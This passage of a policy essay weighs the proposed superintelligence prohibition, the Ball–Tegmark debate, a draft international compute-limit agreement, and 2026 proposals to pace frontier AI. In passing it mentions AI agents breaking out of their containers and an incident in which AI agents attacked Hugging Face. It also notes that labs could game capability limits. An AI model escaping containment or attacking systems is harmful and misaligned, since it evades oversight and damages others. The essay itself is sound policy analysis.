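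Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger argument on lesser harms, since a ban on superintelligence does not address existing systems. They also concede that slowing down "can buy valuable time". A government could follow both pieces of advice, so the dispute is mostly about priorities.

### Present harms and famous names

Other critics think that talk of superintelligence distracts from what AI is doing now. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that scientists who talk earnestly about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Butterick (2026), a lawyer in copyright cases against AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* that the popular disaster scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do not help in making realistic policy.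 Both were writing about such fears in general. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) describes some of the current harms, including lost skills, environmental damage and economic costs that fall on marginalised people.

In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that critics of this kind on the political left have ceded the debate about AI to the right by refusing to engage seriously with it. This point is about tactics, so someone could accept it and still think wages matter more than extinction. Butterick himself concedes that AI agents breaking out of their containers is plausible and already happening. This concession is more telling, because it means at least part of the science fiction has become a present harm.

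FLI has also tried to campaign on more than extinction, in the Statement's preamble and in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. But the critics are right that the Statement does nothing for a worker who loses a job to a system well short of superintelligence. Their claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is harder to assess, because it depends on the assumption that public attention to AI is fixed. A frightening headline might instead lead people to care about those concerns too.

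The famous signatories drew attention to themselves. Semafor singled out Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* remarked that the two scientists had signed "yet another open letter". Readers of such coverage may learn who signed without learning why. FLI can reply that common knowledge requires a large audience, which celebrities such as Prince Harry can reach. Hinton also does not sign every open letter, and he refused to sign one in 2023.

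### Critics of the text

The critics who did address the Statement mostly objected that it specified too little. thezvi collected their exchange with its supporters. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in Trump's White House, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because he expected it to require a powerful global authority. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it would stop only superintelligence.

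The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first discover that others share their concern and can then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark of FLI compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could rightly demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's example does show that a demand can reasonably come before a definition, but it doesn't show that a good definition will follow.

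Ball said he "would have remained silent" if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, since he had taken the condition for a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball. But Ball had found a real difficulty, because scientists might have to experiment on systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that it was safe, and a strict ban might prevent those experiments.

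One of thezvi's readers thought the conditions impossibly strict and asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them. New medicines meet something like the scientific condition, but it is hard to think of a technology that had to wait for strong public approval.

Complaints that the text was too weak were much milder. The closest in thezvi's collection came from Nate Soares, who would have preferred a different statement but signed this one anyway. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that the statement was not a detailed policy and that "much work remains to be done".

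### What the 2023 pause letter achieved

The record of FLI's previous letter is the main evidence that such petitions achieve nothing. The Decoder wrote that the letter made headlines and started a debate but had no impact on the industry's pace, and Semafor wrote that Silicon Valley did not heed it. These are reporters' judgments, not measurements, but no leading laboratory carried out the six-month pause it called for. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company within months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and no government did.

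A later letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories, suggests why. It describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, as Dina reported. Huang rejected this and said that nobody was pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. If the employees are right, an appeal to individual companies had little chance, and a rule that binds all of them, as the Statement proposes, would at least address the problem. Governments would still need to act, which they did not do in 2023.

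The pause letter may have done public debate more harm than good. thezvi declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed, and now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He thinks the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction two months later and gave opponents "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone worried about advanced AI, by accusing them of wanting a pause. This is one commentator's impression, but he supports the cause and signed the 2025 Statement, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

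Krishnan's "Stop AI" label suggests that opponents can use the Statement in the same way. This is a particular risk for Hinton because he also campaigns for modest rules on existing models, and companies that dislike those rules can now point out that he signed a call for a ban.

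## Whether a prohibition could be defined and enforced

Ball and Tegmark continued their argument in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate released on 21 November 2025, a month after the Statement. They disagreed about what a law would forbid, how much power its enforcers would need, and whether China would cooperate.

### What would be banned

Ball's first objection was that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and he thought any definition would also cover systems that people want. He described an AI that had solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. In practice, he said, lawmakers would end up picking a version number, allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7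 because it seemed too scary.

Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. He wanted a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a medicine off the American market until its maker shows that the benefits outweigh the harms. An AI company would have to make its case to independent experts with no financial stake. The standard would rise with the danger, from almost nothing for translation software to proof of control for the most powerful systems. He expected that no company could yet meet the standard for superintelligence, so the rule would effectively ban it.

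Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused babies to be born without limbs. A law against drugs with that one effect would have missed a drug that damaged the kidneys, so regulators make companies look for harms in general. Tegmark incorrectly said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The true history supports his case better, because the FDA had refused to approve the drug and most of the roughly 10,000 victims lived in other countries.

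Ball replied that this was a licensing scheme, not a ban, and later remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. That remark is fair, since Tegmark's scheme resembles Russell's reading of the Statement as a demand for safety measures and makes no provision for public buy-in. Tegmark defended the Statement's wording as deliberately vague, meant to build the political will to have experts draft a law.

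Ball also doubted that the scheme would work. He said aviation regulators check positive claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that does almost everything. Tegmark said companies could quantify the risk, as reactor designers do when they show that a meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. But Ball's argument is stronger, because engineers can test a reactor's valves and pumps, while nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

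In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate from December 2025, he did say that if researchers could turn their worry into a test with an acceptable score, he would support it. He thought the laboratories would probably run it without a law. It remains an open question whether anyone can write such a test.

### The definition applied to the systems of late 2026

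Part of the system Ball imagined arrived about four years early. In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, followed in November. AI has outperformed all humans on these two problems. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the effect on mathematics as disarray.

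The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but AI's abilities are still uneven, as Kapoor and colleagues noted. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but often misread simple pictures would not meet this definition, so the company that built it would not have violated a ban that used it.

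A regulator would then have to decide whether the company may train its next model. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether the new model will fix the trouble with pictures and cross the prohibition's threshold. If the regulator waits for the test results, the system will already exist and a ban on development will have failed.

Acting when a model gets close to superintelligence doesn't help either, because the preamble has no list of tasks and no way of weighting them. The last weaknesses to disappear may also have little to do with danger. For example, a model that could hack and persuade better than any human would remain legal as long as it misread clock faces.

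Tegmark mentioned a paper he had helped write that tried to measure progress toward AGI. It put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A gain of 30 points in one generation leaves a regulator little warning, since one model could be well short of the threshold and its successor nearly at it.

The example also counts against Ball, who expected safety standards to develop gradually from experience over the next decade or longer. A regulator following that schedule may still be gathering experience when AI crosses the line.

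### Who would enforce it

Ball feared whoever would enforce a ban more than he feared losing to China. He argued that only an officially approved group could do the experiments needed to learn whether superintelligence is safe, which would create a monopoly or even a "global governmental cartel". He said his nightmare was a tyranny in which a small elite controlled the technology and a large underclass had little power over their own lives.

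He also expected interest groups to capture the regulator. He wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, but he thought a panel of unions and other stakeholders might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and offered to start by requiring only that companies make a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government.

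thezvi objected that Ball and Krishnan had left only two choices, an all-powerful global authority or superintelligence at the first opportunity. He thought there were others, but the most detailed plan for carrying out the Statement does require an international authority with great power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the Statement and describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Soares and Kokotajlo commented on earlier versions.

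The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

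| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models | Banned |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, and an international technical body could make exceptions, for example for medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. But the draft would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already completed, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. This undercuts thezvi's assurance that a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years, because the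 draft would stop a great deal of work that falls short of superintelligence in order to be sure of preventing it.

To make the limits enforceable, governments would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

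Finding the clusters would be harder than setting the limit. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and say that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would also need physical access at first, because secure monitoring devices built into the chips may take two to five years to develop. Hinton said in July 2025 that no country would open its servers in this way, but the draft depends on two rivals doing so.

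Limits on computation also weaken with time, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

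The council at the top would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries could join its discussions by invitation but could not vote unless the council admitted them. This is close to the cartel Ball predicted. Scher and colleagues concede some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system built by a private company. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would think the surveillance does harm for little benefit.

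They also admit that their numbers are guesses, that the agreement would cost industry heavily and could expose secrets, and that a government might run a hidden project. AI methods that need far less computation could also defeat the whole approach, they concede. They thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025, but that delay could undermine it. They saw no political will to adopt it.

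### Competition with China

Ball told Tegmark that it would be "a really big cost" for the United States to slow down while others did not. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with AI tools it can control. The other is to build something nobody can control. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company do that, because the system might overthrow the Party.

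Tegmark's evidence was a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials of this in 2023. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within a month, but the timing does not show that the warning caused them. A government that prizes control may also wrongly convince itself that it can control a system.

Scher and colleagues give estimates that support Ball's position on a ban by one country. They think an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, acknowledged that a unilateral ban carries competitive risks he could not easily dismiss.

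Better drafting would not have settled the debate, because Ball and Tegmark disagreed about how likely catastrophe was. When the host, Liron Shapira, asked for the chance of catastrophe without further regulation, Ball said about 0.01% and Tegmark said over 90%. Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot. Even so, someone who thinks the danger is remote will reject burdens that someone who expects disaster would gladly accept.

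### Limits on pace and capability

In autumn 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed their own limits, but neither proposed a prohibition. Dario Amodei's proposal came first, on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; he does not cite the Statement as a reason.

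He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. "Pacing does not mean halting," he wrote, and he hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

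Hinton called the plan sensible, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In November's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well more than he argues for it. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

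Anthropic's own measures are modest. Landymore reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

A limit on the speed of AI development would also need definitions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify which uses of computing power such a limit should cover. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect rule, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let a company evade the limit by relabeling what it does.

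On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. The Statement would instead prevent any superintelligence until the Statement's conditions are met.

Their measure of capability, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed shared limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word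 a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

This has an advantage over the preamble's definition, because developers can measure perplexity early and use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory that had reached the limit could put its computing power into that stage and produce a much more capable model with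 the same official score. Kaplan warns that the limit would push laboratories to do this, and that they could easily game the measure. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings. They could win without a new regulator or a definition of superintelligence, but a victory would not bind developers in China.

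### What would end it

The Statement's first condition, a broad scientific consensus, depends on who counts as a scientist. Tegmark wanted experts with no money at stake. That would exclude most of the people who work on the strongest models, and they know things about those models that outsiders don't. Including them would give a say to people whose shares would gain value if the ban ended.

It also depends on how many experts must agree and how small a risk they must agree on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably gave a lower chance, so if a simple majority who put the risk below 10% counted as a consensus, there would have been one two years before the Statement. Nine in ten experts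 might never agree that the risk is as low as the one Tegmark quoted for reactors.

Ball worries that scientists could not reach a consensus without building superintelligence. The draft agreement would partly address this by leaving existing models available for study, and Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. But he also thinks that researchers could learn little about today's models from those of 2023, and they may learn just as little about superintelligence from today's.

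Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions, including a years-long record of solving safety problems and a single, internationally monitored development project. They expect this could take decades. The council would have to agree to relax the limits, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely.

Their suggested conditions do not include public approval, which is the Statement's second condition and the harder one to measure. Poll results depend heavily on wording, and FLI's survey can yield either 64% or 95% against a race to superintelligence. Opinion also changes, and a majority that lasted a month could permit something that no later majority could undo. A vote in a legislature would be steadier and would suit Ball, who prefers deliberative bodies to what he called "raw democratic will".

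Neither a poll nor a vote settles whose approval counts. Superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nigeria, who can't vote there. China, one of the two countries whose consent the draft requires, holds no competitive national elections in which its public could approve or refuse.
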